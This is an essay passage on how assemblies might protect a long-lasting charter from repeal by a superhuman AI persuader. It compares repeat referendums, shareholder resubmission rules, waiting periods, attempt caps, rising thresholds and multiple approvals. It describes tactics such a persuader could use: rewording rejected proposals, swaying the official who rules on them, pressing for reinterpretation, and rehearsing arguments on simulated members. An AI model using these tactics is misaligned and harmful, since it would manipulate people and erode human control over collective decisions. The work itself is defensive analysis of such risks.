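Deller considers whether people's natural wariness might protect them, and finds a problem either way. If their wariness lets AI arguments through, the bad ones come in with the good, but if it is strong enough to stop them all, people lose the good ones too. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* (2025), for example, found that AI could talk people out of conspiracy theories and other unfounded beliefs, and that it made no detectable difference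 whether people thought they were talking to a human expert. The results fit the view that the facts persuaded people. Anyone who refused to listen to any AI would have kept their false beliefs.

McKenna agrees with Deller about what is lost but thinks Deller has the wrong cause. In McKenna's view, AI arguments could cause this loss even if they were no more persuasive than good human ones, provided there were enough of them. Systems working for every side of a question could produce more arguments than anyone could examine, and since their conclusions would conflict, many would have to be wrong. The moissanite did its damage because there was so much of it, not because each stone passed the test so well. McKenna also points out that human intellectuals have always argued well for incompatible conclusions without making argument useless, and suggests that this is because good arguments have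 been slow and difficult to write.

On this account, it would be a mistake to wait and see whether AI becomes superhumanly persuasive, because arguments of ordinary quality are enough to cause the problem when they are easy to produce. McKenna doubts that rules about individual AI products would help much against so many arguments. An assembly can at least choose what it reads in session and ask for evidence that is hard to fake. But its members will form many of their opinions outside its sessions, where they encounter the same excess of arguments as everyone else.

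## Repeat votes and the rules that limit them

No assembly has yet faced a superhuman persuader, but people have been trying to change constitutions for more than two centuries. The U.S. Senate's *Measures Proposed to Amend the Constitution* counts about 11,985 proposals from 1789 to January 2025. Of these, 27 became amendments, a success rate of about 0.2%. (Richard Albert's *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* gives 0.002%, an error in converting the fraction to a percentage.) If each attempt had a 0.2% chance of success, a charter that faced one repeal attempt a year would have about a two-in-three chance of being repealed within 500 years.

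But the 12,000 proposals had many different aims, from abolishing the Electoral College to banning flag burning, so any single article of the Constitution faced only a small share of them. Members of Congress also often introduce identical resolutions on a popular issue, partly because of limits on the number of cosponsors, and most proposals die without a vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Proposals to Amend the U.S. Constitution* counts 33 amendments that Congress sent to the states, which ratified 27 of them. The success rate is therefore 0.2% if every proposal counts as an attempt, or 82% if only the amendments sent to the states do.

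The proposed amendment to require a balanced federal budget is closer to a series of attempts at one thing. According to the Pew Research Center (2018), the House of Representatives passed it by 300 to 132 in January 1995. The Senate voted 65 to 35 in favor that March and 64 to 35 in favor in June 1996, both times two votes short of the required two-thirds. In 1997 it fell one vote short. Despite these near misses, only 47 senators supported a similar amendment in 2011.

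The chance of amending the Constitution has also varied a great deal under the same rules. Albert divides the Constitution's life into thirds and finds fifteen amendments in the first, seven in the second and five in the last. Yet about a century ago the country adopted four in less than a decade, and some members of Congress were so worried about how easy amendment was that they tried to make it harder. Albert thinks amendment is now practically impossible, mainly because the parties are too divided to form the necessary majorities.

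Failed attempts may also make later attempts more likely to fail. In *The Constructive Unamendability of the U.S. Constitution* (2023), Albert argues that the longer Americans go without amending their Constitution, the more they assume that nobody can. Many also revere the document, and he cites research showing that people who revere it more are less willing to change it. A charter might gain the same protection with age, which would be a reason to expect each attempt's chance of success to fall, at least for a while.

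Albert nevertheless thinks amendment will almost certainly become possible again if the Constitution lasts long enough. If he is right, the Constitution meets Steel's weaker condition for eventual change, which allows any number of hopeless attempts between promising ones. A charter's defenders could therefore win easily for a century and still be wrong to expect the same in the next.

### How long constitutions last

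Most constitutions last far less than 500 years. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, found that only half survive for more than nineteen years. Lifespans vary widely by region. The legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones puts the average at 43 years in Western Europe, the United States and Canada. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) cites Ginsburg and Melton's count that 14 of about 900 national constitutions had lasted at least 100 years.

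The yearly risk of replacement seems to fall slightly with age. I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), a blog post about the same research, puts the risk at about 27 in 1,000 when a constitution is fifteen years old and 20 in 1,000 when it is fifty. (These figures don't quite fit the nineteen-year median, since at least half of all constitutions would last 25 years if the risk never exceeded 27 in 1,000.) A constitution with the lower risk every year would have about one chance in 24,000 of lasting 500 years. Part of the decline may be due to the Lindy effect, because weak constitutions fail young.

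These numbers are weak evidence about argument, because many constitutions end in coups, wars and revolutions. They also measure how long a document lasts rather than how long its commitments last. When a country replaces its constitution, it often copies much of the old one, so a ban on slavery can last through several constitutions. A commitment can also end while the constitution stays in force. Norway's constitution dates from 1814 and originally barred Jews from the country. Its parliament rejected proposals to lift the ban in 1842, 1845 and 1848, and lifted it in 1851. Ginsburg and Melton credit the constitution's long life to how easily Norwegians can change it. The charter's drafters could not use easy amendment to protect a particular rule, because it preserves the document by letting people remove rules.

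### When opinion drifts one way

Making a law harder to change may not protect it if opinion keeps moving against it. Michael Gilbert's *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse*, a 2017 law review article, explains why with a simple model. Suppose a tax stands at 1%, and three legislators want it at 2%, 10% and 20%. By majority vote they could raise it to 10%. If the vote must be unanimous, they can raise it to 3% at most, because the legislator who wants 2% will refuse any rate further from 2% than the current 1%.

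Now suppose all three gradually come to want higher taxes. Each time the most cautious legislator's preference rises, the others can get another small increase. The law keeps changing, as it would under majority rule, but it always lags behind what most of them want. Gilbert concludes that in such cases strict rules for changing a law provide neither stability nor responsiveness, and that a people living under many such laws may eventually discard the whole constitution. He thinks this happened to France's Fourth Republic. Reformers began pressing for a stronger executive in 1950 but won only minor amendments in 1954, and the constitution collapsed during the Algerian crisis of 1958.

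A persuader could use this process against the charter. Suppose the assembly consists of three blocs that must all agree to any amendment. They initially want the charter to last 480, 400 and 300 years, and they settle on 480, the most cautious bloc's preference. Every ten years the persuader lowers each bloc's preferred term by 20 years, and the assembly again follows the most cautious bloc. By year 160 the term is down to 160 years and the charter expires. Each amendment looks modest because it removes only 20 years, and members who joined later may not realise how far the term has already fallen.

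Gilbert admits that the theory is hard to test, since legislatures rarely vote on the bigger changes they would have rejected. His best evidence comes from state ballots with two conflicting proposals that he could rank by how much they would change. The milder proposal won more votes in 24 of 37 cases, which would happen by chance about one time in twenty. The model also applies only to laws that people can adjust by degrees. A charter with no intermediate settings would stand unchanged until enough members wanted to abolish it. The drafters might prefer that, because the persuader would have to win a vote on abolishing the whole charter. But they would need to write a charter that nobody could shorten or add exemptions to.

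### Putting the same question twice

Several countries have put a question to voters, received a No and later asked again.

| Question | Yes at the first vote | Yes at the second vote | Time between votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowing divorce in Ireland | 36.5% (1986) | 50.3% (1995) | 9 years |
| Irish approval of the EU's Nice Treaty | 46.1% (2001) | 62.9% (2002) | 16 months |
| Irish approval of the EU's Lisbon Treaty | 46.6% (2008) | 67.1% (2009) | 16 months |
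| Votes for women in Swiss national elections | 33.1% (1959) | 65.7% (1971) | 12 years |
| Sovereignty for Quebec | 40.4% (1980) | 49.4% (1995) | 15 years |

Support rose in all five cases, by between 9 and 33 percentage points, and the answer changed in four of them. Repetition by itself explains little of this, so the cases are weaker evidence that persistence wins than they appear to be.

Hardly any No voters seem to have changed their minds between the two Nice votes. About 529,000 people voted No in 2001 and about 535,000 in 2002, while the Yes vote doubled from 453,000 to 906,000. Turnout had been only 35% the first time, and the government's second campaign brought out supporters who had stayed at home. The treaty was the same, but the government had obtained a declaration on Irish neutrality and added a constitutional ban on joining an EU common defence.

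Between the Lisbon votes, by contrast, the No vote fell by about 268,000, which means many No voters either changed sides or stopped voting. By the second vote, the other EU countries had promised that Ireland would keep its commissioner and had given guarantees on tax, neutrality and abortion. Ireland's banks had also come close to collapse, which made a quarrel with Europe look more dangerous. The vote totals alone cannot show how much each change contributed to the fall in the No vote.

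After voters rejected the divorce proposal in 1986, governments passed laws on property, pensions and separation to answer opponents' warnings that divorced wives would lose their homes and farms. The proposal passed in 1995 by only 9,114 votes. Public opinion had also been changing, and it continued to change after the vote. In 2019, 82% of voters agreed to remove the compulsory four years of separation from the constitution. The first rejection led to a better proposal, which is one purpose of allowing repeat votes.

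Switzerland put essentially the same question to an all-male electorate in both years. By the second vote, twelve years later, the group of men voting had changed, and several cantons (the states of the Swiss federation) had let women vote in their own elections without ill effects. This is the clearest case of changed opinion, and few people today would wish that a rule had prevented the second vote.

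Quebec's government asked voters for different things in its two sovereignty referendums. In 1980 it sought permission to negotiate sovereignty along with an economic association with Canada, and promised another referendum on the outcome. In 1995 it sought permission to declare sovereignty after offering Canada a partnership. Between the votes, two attempts to reform Canada's constitution failed, which angered many Quebecers. The second proposal lost by about 54,000 votes out of nearly five million. No Quebec government held another sovereignty referendum in the next thirty years, though a persistent persuader would have tried again quickly. Defeat ends careers and exhausts supporters in human campaigns, but an AI system may not face those consequences.

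A list like this also exaggerates how often second attempts succeed. Governments usually call another vote only when they expect to win it, and people remember the reversals. Norwegians voted against joining the European Community by 53.5% in 1972 and against joining the European Union by 52.2% in 1994, but few arguments about persistence mention those two votes. If officials drop 90 of 100 rejected proposals, hold second votes on the ten most promising and win seven, 70% of the second votes will have succeeded, although only 7% of the rejected proposals ever passed.

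### The record of shareholder votes

Shareholder votes at American companies provide a much larger sample. Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, lets shareholders require a company to put certain proposals to a vote of all its owners. Most of these votes are advisory. In *Clearing the Bar*, Whitehill (2018) found that a third of the more than 3,600 proposals voted on from 2011 to 2018 went to a vote at least twice at the same company.

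Few of the repeated proposals ever won. The SEC's *Procedural Requirements and Resubmission Thresholds Under Exchange Act Rule 14a-8* (Federal Register, 2019) reports that 54 of the 864 proposals shareholders resubmitted between 2011 and 2018 eventually received a majority, which is 6.25% (the document says 6.5%). About 90% of the proposals that won did so the first time. Of those that won later, 60% had received at least 40% on their first vote.

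We would expect this pattern if repeated votes sort proposals by how much shareholders like them, rather than wear voters down. Proposals that most shareholders like pass at once, near misses sometimes pass later, and the rest keep losing. But the data cover only eight years, and support can build over a longer period. An investor group told the SEC that average support for proposals about climate change had risen from about 5% in 1999 to 38% in 2017, though votes in any few years of that period would have been mostly defeats.

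Shareholder votes also show what a few persistent people can do when proposals are easy to submit. EIN Presswire's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime* (2026) describes a 2026 speech in which the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said that one individual was behind about 41% of the proposals voted on in the latest season. Only 8% of that person's proposals won majorities. That rate is poor for a campaigner who has to win most of the time, but an 8% chance per attempt would be very good for a persuader who needs to win only once to repeal a commitment permanently.

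### Waiting periods

The simplest way to limit repetition is to make the losing side wait. Some of the American states that allow initiatives, in which citizens put laws on the ballot by petition, restrict how soon the same measure can return. Italy does the same for abrogative referendums, in which voters can repeal an existing law. The table applies each waiting period to the 500-year charter, assuming that someone calls a vote as soon as the rule allows and that each vote has a 1% chance of repealing the charter.

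| Rule | Minimum wait | Votes in 500 years | Chance of repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US union elections in the same group of workers | 1 year | 500 | 99% |
| Nebraska initiatives | 3 years | 167 | 81% |
| Wyoming initiatives, after a defeat | 5 years | 100 | 63% |
| Italian abrogative referendums, after a defeat | 5 years | 100 | 63% |
| Massachusetts initiatives | 6 years (two state elections must pass) | 83 | 57% |
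| Northern Ireland polls on joining the Republic of Ireland | 7 years | 71 | 51% |

Even with the seven-year wait, the chance of repeal is roughly 50%. Unlike New Caledonia's cap of three independence votes, a waiting period spreads the attempts out without limiting their total. If each vote carried a 1% chance of repeal, the assembly could vote only about once every 50 years to keep the overall risk below 10%. If the charter turned out to be a mistake, people who narrowly lost a vote to repeal it might never get another in their working lives. To keep the risk below 10% with a seven-year wait, the chance of repeal per vote would have to be no more than about one in 670, which is still much easier to achieve than the one in 4,700 needed with annual votes.

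Waiting could also change the chance that each vote succeeds. In the persuasion experiments, most of the AI's effect on people's opinions faded over the following months, so a delay would help against a persuader that had almost won over enough members and only needed to keep arguing. But the members' memory of why they voted no would also fade, and after seven years some would have left.

The effect of a waiting period depends on what triggers it. Italy's five-year bar applies when voters reject repeal of a law, but it has not stopped a question from returning after a referendum that failed because fewer than half the electorate took part. In April 1999, a proposal to abolish proportional seats in the lower house won over 90% of the votes cast but failed on a turnout of 49.6%. Campaigners put it to a vote again in May 2000, when turnout was 32%. Opponents of an Italian proposal often tell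 their supporters to stay at home, but defeating it this way leaves them without the protection of the waiting period.

Defenders can exploit a waiting period too. If any failed proposal starts a seven-year bar, the charter's supporters could introduce one they expect to fail whenever they fear a serious challenge. Nebraska and Massachusetts prevent a related trick, bringing back a rejected question with its wording reversed, by applying their limits to a measure whether it is put "affirmatively or negatively". An assembly could require a proposal to have a certain number of sincere sponsors before its defeat starts the bar, but someone would have to judge their sincerity.

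### Support thresholds

The SEC's rule lets a defeated proposal return without waiting if it received enough support, a condition that dates from 1948. From 1954, a company could leave out a proposal that had received less than 3% support after one vote, 6% after two or 10% after three or more. The SEC (2020) raised these thresholds to 5%, 15% and 25%, counting votes over the previous five years. A proposal that falls short can return three years after its last vote.

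The thresholds rise because a proposal that could eventually pass should gain support as shareholders become familiar with it. The SEC estimated that about 85% of the proposals resubmitted between 2011 and 2018 would have met the new thresholds, and that only one of the 54 proposals that eventually passed would have missed them. The rule therefore saves some time and blocks very few proposals that shareholders would have come to accept.

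For the same reason, a threshold would do little to protect the charter. It removes the proposals least likely to pass and keeps the dangerous ones. In the debating experiments, 48% of the people who had opposed a position supported it after one conversation with an AI, so a superhuman persuader should have no trouble keeping the support of 25% of an assembly. It could then bring its proposal back every year without waiting. The threshold might even help the persuader by removing bad proposals that would otherwise make members tired of the subject.

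The rule's history shows that people can keep trying to change a limit on repeated attempts. The SEC tried to raise the lower thresholds in 1983, but a court struck the change down because the agency had not given proper notice. It proposed higher ones in 1997, withdrew them after shareholders objected, and succeeded on the third try in 2020. On 16 September 2026, the SEC proposed rescinding the whole rule in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), arguing that Congress never gave the agency the authority to make it. *Filling The Void* (2026), an article by the law firm A&O Shearman dated 26 November, describes the rescission as still only a proposal and likely to end up in court if adopted.

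Rescission would remove both the resubmission thresholds and the federal right to have a proposal included, leaving these questions to state law and company rules. This would probably make repeated proposals harder at most companies. In an assembly, the persuader would instead try to make them easier by keeping the right to propose repeal and removing only the limit on using it.

Repealing the resubmission limit may be easier than repealing the charter, because a change to the rules of procedure sounds harmless. Levinson (2011) raises the general problem in *Parchment and Politics*. People often explain why a commitment holds by pointing to the court or voting rule that protects it, but then need to explain why the powerful leave that court or rule alone. Still, Levinson thinks procedures can be more durable than the outcomes they protect. For example, a resubmission limit that applied to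 every subject would have defenders who cared nothing about the charter. At the very least, the assembly should make the limit as hard to repeal as the charter itself.

### What counts as the same proposal

All these rules depend on someone recognising a rejected proposal when it comes back in different words. The SEC's rule originally covered "substantially the same proposal". In 1983 the agency changed this to "substantially the same subject matter", because some shareholders were keeping an issue on the ballot by altering their proposals slightly each year. SEC staff then compared the concerns behind two proposals rather than the specific actions proposed.

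Suppose the persuader wants the assembly to allow people to edit grief out of future children. It could propose abolishing the charter, cutting its term to 50 years, exempting grief from it, exempting anything that a panel of AI advisers endorses, or defining "irreversible" so that an archived design makes a change reversible. Under a narrow test these are five different proposals, and the assembly can vote on each of them every seven years. That allows 355 votes in 500 years. If each vote has a 1% chance of passing, the chance of repeal rises from about half with one proposal to 97% with five. A persuader that can write a thousand drafts overnight would make more than five proposals, which would raise the chance further.

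A broad test would treat all five as one subject, but it would also block proposals that deserve a hearing. Suppose the assembly rejects abolition, and a year later doctors discover that the charter's wording forbids a new vaccine. Correcting the wording would mean amending the charter, so under a broad test the correction would have to wait six more years while people died. An exception for new circumstances could allow it sooner, but the SEC considered such an exception in 2019 and decided against it because it would often be difficult to tell how a new development would affect the vote. The exception could also let an AI adviser reopen the question every week by finding a new circumstance.

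The assembly could use a different test for each purpose. For instance, it could bar any proposal that would *permit* something the rejected one would have permitted. The vaccine correction would pass this test, and all five of the persuader's versions would fail because each would allow people to edit grief. Someone would still have to work out what a proposal would permit, and the persuader could draft one whose effects became clear only later.

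Limits on who may propose are even weaker. The SEC allows each person one proposal per company meeting, and it has worried since 1976 that people would get around this by having others submit proposals for them. Its 2020 amendments extended the limit to representatives acting for several shareholders. A persuader with thousands of human allies could still have each of them submit a proposal, and some of them would not know where their ideas came from.

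### Persuading the person who decides

By a convention dating from 1604, the House of Commons does not vote twice in the same session on substantially the same question. The Speaker decides whether a question counts as the same. In January 2019 the House rejected the government's agreement on leaving the European Union by 230 votes, and in March it rejected a version with added legal assurances by 149. On 18 March the Speaker, John Bercow, ruled that the government could not hold a third vote unless it changed the proposal in substance. On 29 March the government put forward the withdrawal agreement without the political declaration that had accompanied it. Bercow accepted this as a different question, and the House rejected the agreement by 58 votes.

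The losing margin fell each time, so these members did become easier to win over, though many were responding to a closer deadline and fear of worse outcomes. The rule forced the government to change its proposal but not to give up. The rule also lapses at the end of a session, and the government largely controls when that happens. After a renegotiation and an election, a new House approved a revised agreement in December 2019.

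Elsewhere other officials make this decision. In Massachusetts the attorney general certifies that an initiative is not substantially the same as a recent one. In Northern Ireland the British government's Secretary of State calls the poll, and must do so if a majority for unification appears likely. Under such arrangements the persuader has to convince only one official, rather than an assembly, that a vote should be allowed. Suppose the persuader submits a reworded proposal in every year when the seven-year rule forbids a vote, and the official wrongly accepts one in ten. That adds about 43 votes to the 71 that the rule allows, and raises the chance of repeal from 51% to 68%. The official may well consult an AI adviser about the wording.

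Shareholder proposals show what happens when a regulator no longer wants to judge which proposals companies can exclude. SEC staff used to advise companies on this, but in November 2025 they stopped giving substantive answers to most requests. *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* (Keel, May and colleagues, 2026) describes how the staff ended the practice entirely on 14 August 2026. Companies now have to decide for themselves, and shareholders who disagree can sue. Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026) counts five lawsuits in a single month, compared with fewer than 30 in the previous 50 years. A court is probably harder to sway than an agency's staff, but a persuader that can afford to keep suing gets a new series of attempts.

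A persuader may also avoid the vote by taking its case to whoever interprets the commitment. Men in the Swiss canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden refused to let women vote in cantonal affairs in 1973, 1982 and April 1990. That November, Switzerland's highest court ruled that the canton's constitution already gave women the vote, because its words for citizens had to be read as including women. The outcome was just, but by the definitions used for the charter it was a repeal by reinterpretation, since the wording had not changed. No waiting period for votes could have prevented it.

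Governments have moved questions in this way too. French and Dutch voters rejected a proposed constitution for the European Union in 2005. European leaders put most of its contents into the Lisbon Treaty, which the French and Dutch parliaments approved without another referendum. In the United States, according to Albert, people who want constitutional change have turned from amending the Constitution to judges, ordinary laws and the presidency. He says this is both a cause and a result of the difficulty of amendment. Gilbert points out that the Supreme Court decides by majority, so five justices can make a change too large to pass as an amendment. If the charter's drafters make repeal difficult and leave interpretation to a small court, the persuader will probably spend most of its time on the judges.

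### Influence between votes

A resubmission limit restricts formal proposals, but the persuader can keep trying to change members' minds without making one. During a seven-year wait, the persuader can advise members every day, test arguments on simulations of them, and help choose their successors. The next vote comes at the end of a seven-year campaign and may be much more dangerous than a vote held after one year.

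The wait helps less the more the chance of success grows between votes. If the chance stays at 1% per vote, the seven-year rule cuts the risk over 500 years from 99% to 51%. If the extra time raises it to 3%, the risk is 88%. If it rises to 6.8%, the combined chance of seven yearly attempts at 1%, the wait doesn't reduce the risk. The rule most hinders a persuader if its effects fade or the members stop listening, and it may not hinder a trusted adviser whose influence grows with every useful answer.

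The assembly could try to restrict the conversations as well as the votes. American labour law does this on a small scale by barring both sides from giving speeches to assembled workers on working time in the last 24 hours before a union election. A similar silence before a vote on the charter would keep members from voting while the persuader's effect on them was strongest. If the silence lasted seven years, members could not discuss with their advisers whether the charter was right, and they would reach the next vote having learned nothing from those advisers since the last one.

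## Attempt budgets, rising thresholds and multiple approvals

A seven-year wait between votes slows a persuader down, but the risk still adds up. To keep the total risk low however long the persuader keeps trying, the drafters could limit the number of attempts in advance, make each attempt harder than the one before, or require several separate bodies to agree. All three work in theory, but they differ in what the drafters have to know about the persuader and in how easily someone can abuse them.

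### Lockouts after failed passwords

Login systems have used attempt budgets for decades. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the current login guideline (SP 800-63B) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires agencies to disable a password or code generator after at most 100 consecutive failures. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so 100 guesses have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including the right one. NIST chose 100 to balance that risk against the trouble of restoring accounts after people use up their tries.

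The cap works because the designers know how likely each guess is to succeed. When users choose their own passwords, the designers don't know this likelihood, so they have to control it. Many people would choose a password like "123456", so the guideline requires sites to reject common passwords. The list of rejected passwords must be long enough that an attacker is unlikely to guess the user's password before reaching the cap.

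The protection an attempt limit gives depends on each attempt's chance of success. Under NIST's guidelines, a fingerprint or face scanner may accept a random stranger at most once in 10,000 tries, and one that can detect forgeries may allow 100 consecutive failures. A stranger who used all 100 tries would have about a 1% chance of getting in. But that error rate applies to strangers who make no effort to look like the user. For forged fingers and faces, NIST recommends only that fewer than 7% get through in tests. If each forgery had a 7% chance, at least one in 100 tries would almost certainly succeed.

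A superhuman persuader is more like the forger than the stranger. If the charter allowed ten repeal attempts in 500 years, the total risk of repeal would be about 1% if each attempt had a 0.1% chance of success, and about 65% if each had a 10% chance. A cap keeps small risks from adding up over centuries, but it does little against a persuader likely to win one of its first few votes. Nobody can calculate a speech's chance of success the way they can calculate the chance of guessing a six-digit code.

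A cap also limits only the attempts that someone counts. An attacker who steals a file of scrambled passwords can test unlimited guesses on another computer, so NIST requires a scrambling method that makes each guess slow. A persuader that rehearses on simulated members can similarly test arguments without those attempts counting toward the cap.

Unlike codes, people who approve requests can also wear down. In an "authentication fatigue" attack, the attacker sends login requests to a user's phone until the user approves one to make them stop. NIST no longer accepts logins that a user can approve without actually comparing the codes on two devices. The user now has to transfer a code from one device to the other, and can't just pick it from a short list, because they could guess. An assembly could copy this by requiring each member who votes for repeal to write out, unaided, what the repeal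 would permit, which is harder for a tired member than raising a hand.

### New Caledonia's three votes

New Caledonia, a French territory in the South Pacific, had an attempt budget for votes on independence, a question about as serious as the charter. In the 1998 Nouméa Accord, the French government and local leaders for and against independence agreed to put off a vote for up to twenty years and then allow at most three. Under the English text published by the United Nations, one-third of the members of the territory's Congress could call another vote after the first No and again after the second. After a third No, the parties would meet "to consider the situation thus created". The existing institutions would remain until voters approved something new.

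| Vote | Yes | No | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | 43.3% | 56.7% | 81% |
| October 2020 | 46.7% | 53.3% | 86% |
| December 2021 | 3.5% | 96.5% | 44% |

Support for independence rose by 3.4 points between the first two votes. Another rise of that size would have taken it to about 50.2%, though a scholar at the University of New Caledonia doubted that the gap would have closed that far. COVID-19 killed about 280 people in the territory in late 2021, and leaders of the indigenous Kanak people, whose mourning can last a year, asked France to postpone the third vote. France refused and the independence parties boycotted the vote, so it didn't show whether support had kept rising. The Yes vote fell from 71,533 to 2,747, while the No vote fell only from 81,503 to 75,720. The main independence coalition, the FLNKS, has never recognised the result.

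A cap on attempts makes the last attempt more valuable than the earlier ones, because the losers cannot try again. Both sides therefore have a strong reason to fight over when it happens. A patient persuader would save its last attempt for a crisis, and the charter's defenders would try to force the vote while the persuader was weak.

The parties have not agreed on what the third No meant. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls the 2021 vote disastrous and describes a deep political impasse ever since. The dispute moved to who may vote in local elections. The Accord excludes many French residents who arrived after 1998, and a plan to admit more of them set off riots in May 2024. Tastan Sevinc (2026), in *Pro-France loyalists lead in New Caledonia's Southern Province election as turnout falls*, reports 14 deaths and more than €2 billion in damage.

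The demand for independence also persisted. The Straits Times' *New Caledonia loyalists emerge largest bloc after election, lack majority* reports that independence parties won 26 of the 54 seats in Congress in June 2026, against 24 for the alliance that wants to stay French. Only 18 seats would have been needed to call a fourth vote if the Accord had allowed one. In November the French minister for overseas territories said she would respect the local parties' choice not to resume talks on the territory's status before the French president's term ends, according to Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *Avenir institutionnel* (2026).

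With no votes left under the Accord, independence campaigners have turned to the French presidential election of 2027. The FLNKS supports the left-wing candidate Jean-Luc Mélenchon, whose party wants New Caledonia to become independent on 1 January 2028. DNC's *Présidentielle 2027* predicts that the election will become a kind of referendum on independence. Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *Jean-Luc Mélenchon promet un référendum sur l'indépendance de la Nouvelle Calédonie* (2026) reports that Mélenchon has also promised an actual referendum on it among French voters. The Accord's cap would not cover that vote, because it limits only how often New Caledonians vote on the question.

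New Caledonia is still French, so the cap has served defenders of the status quo for at least five years, but the losing side has not stopped trying. A third vote that both sides accepted might have settled more. The comparison with the charter is imperfect, because many people think a colonised people should be able to ask for independence as often as it likes. Still, the drafters should decide in advance what happens when the budget runs out and which other bodies could then take up the question.

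### A threshold that rises with each attempt

A rising threshold lets attempts continue forever. Suppose the drafters will accept a total risk of 1%. They divide it among all future attempts, giving the k-th attempt a share in proportion to 1/k². The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, or about 1.645, so the k-th share is

1% × 6/(π²k²) ≈ 0.61%/k²

The first attempt is allowed at most a 0.61% chance of success, the second 0.15%, the tenth 0.006% and the hundredth 0.00006%. If the assembly can keep every attempt within its limit, the chance that any of them ever succeeds is at most 1%, even if the attempts affect one another.

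The idea of spending risk comes from medical trials, where researchers want to look at the results early but each look gives a useless drug another chance to seem effective. In 1983 the biostatisticians Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed treating the permitted error as a budget. A trial that allows a 5% chance of approving a useless drug might spend 1% of it at the first look and the other 4% later. The less the researchers spend at a look, the stronger the evidence they require, so that a useless drug is less likely to pass. A trial ends, so it can divide its budget into a finite number of shares, but the charter faces unlimited attempts and needs an endless series of shares, such as 1/k².

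For evidence, the price of this protection is low. Suppose a persuader keeps running separate studies of the grief drug. To pass, the first would need a result about 2.5 standard errors above what chance alone predicts. The tenth would need 3.8, the hundredth 4.9 and the thousandth 5.7. Precision grows with the square root of the number of volunteers, so the thousandth study would need only about five times as many volunteers as the first to establish the same effect. A fixed cap would have excluded that study whatever it found. (The betting account based on Ville's inequality gives similar protection, and it does not need a count of the studies.)

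The assembly could try the same thing with votes. Suppose it has 100 members and the persuader wins over each of them independently with a 48% chance, the rate at which people changed sides in the experiments with the debaters. The assembly could then meet the 1% budget with these requirements:

| Attempt | Permitted chance of success | Votes needed for repeal |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.61% | 62 |
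| 10th | 0.006% | 68 |
| 100th | 0.00006% | 73 |
| 1,000th | 0.0000006% | 77 |

These requirements are surprisingly mild, but they depend on the 48%. If the persuader has a 60% chance of winning over each member, the first attempt has about a 38% chance of reaching 62 votes instead of 0.61%. The requirements also depend on members changing their minds independently. If one argument in a hundred appeals to nearly everybody, each new argument has a 1% chance of passing whether the assembly requires 62 votes or 77.

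To stay within a risk budget, the assembly has to count the attempts, including those that never reach a vote, and know the highest chance of success an attempt could have under a given rule. In a drug trial, researchers can calculate how often a useless drug would appear to work, because probability theory describes how results vary by chance. No comparable theory describes how often a bad argument will win 68 votes. The drafters could estimate this from past votes, but those estimates would be too low if the persuader improved after they set the thresholds.

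### Charging only for attempts that reveal something

Every attempt, even a hopeless one, uses up part of either kind of budget. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues found a way to avoid this for data analysis in their 2015 paper *The Reusable Holdout*. Analysts commonly build a model on one set of data and check it on a second set they have set aside, called the holdout set. If they keep adjusting the model after each check, they gradually fit it to chance patterns in the holdout set too, and the check no longer shows whether the model works on new data.

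Dwork and colleagues put an algorithm between the analyst and the holdout set. When the analyst asks a question, such as how accurate a model is, the algorithm computes the answer on both the training set and the holdout set. If the two answers roughly agree, it returns the training-set answer, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added and deducts from the budget. It also adds noise to the threshold, so that the analyst cannot learn much from which answers reduce the budget. Once the budget runs out, the analyst needs fresh data.

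With this method, the holdout set has to grow only with the logarithm of the total number of questions, and roughly with the square root of the number that use up some of the budget. In one demonstration, the data had random labels, so no model could really do better than 50%. After an analyst used an ordinary holdout set to choose variables, the model seemed more than 60% accurate on that set. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%.

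An assembly could attempt something similar with two panels of citizens. The persuader could talk to the first panel as much as it liked, while the second would live apart and read only the final proposal. A clerk would compare the two verdicts in private. If they roughly agreed, the clerk would announce the first panel's verdict. If they differed, the persuader had probably found arguments that worked on the first panel in particular, and the clerk would count this against the budget.

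The comparison fails because people remember what they read. A data set is the same after a thousand questions, so the only danger is what the answers reveal, but a panel that has read a thousand proposals for repeal has changed, even if the clerk never announces its verdicts. The assembly could draw a new second panel by lot each time, though this would be expensive. Even then, the method would catch only arguments tailored to the first panel. If an argument for repeal contained a flaw that almost nobody could see, both panels would accept it and the clerk would find nothing wrong.

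### Requiring several bodies to agree

Neither a cap nor a rising threshold is needed if repeal requires enough separate approvals. Suppose m bodies must all agree, for instance the assembly, a court and several citizens' juries. If the persuader wins over each of them independently with probability p, it wins over all of them with probability pᵐ. Over n attempts the total risk is at most n × pᵐ, and to keep that at or below 1% the drafters need

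m ≥ log(100n)/log(1/p)

| Chance of persuading each body | 10,000 attempts | 1 million attempts | 100 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 bodies | 8 bodies | 10 bodies |
| 50% | 20 bodies | 27 bodies | 34 bodies |
| 90% | 132 bodies | 175 bodies | 219 bodies |

The number of bodies needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts. If each body has a 10% chance of being persuaded on a given attempt, one more body offsets a tenfold increase in attempts. A persuader that tried every day for 500 years would make about 183,000 attempts, and eight such bodies would keep its total chance of success to about 0.2%. A single assembly would match six such bodies only if the persuader had a one-in-a-million chance of success on each attempt.

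Of the defences so far, this one holds up best against repeated attempts. The drafters don't need to know exactly how many attempts there will be, and they can add a few bodies in case their guess is wrong. They still need a rough idea of how likely each body is to be persuaded, because the scheme becomes absurd if that chance is 90%.

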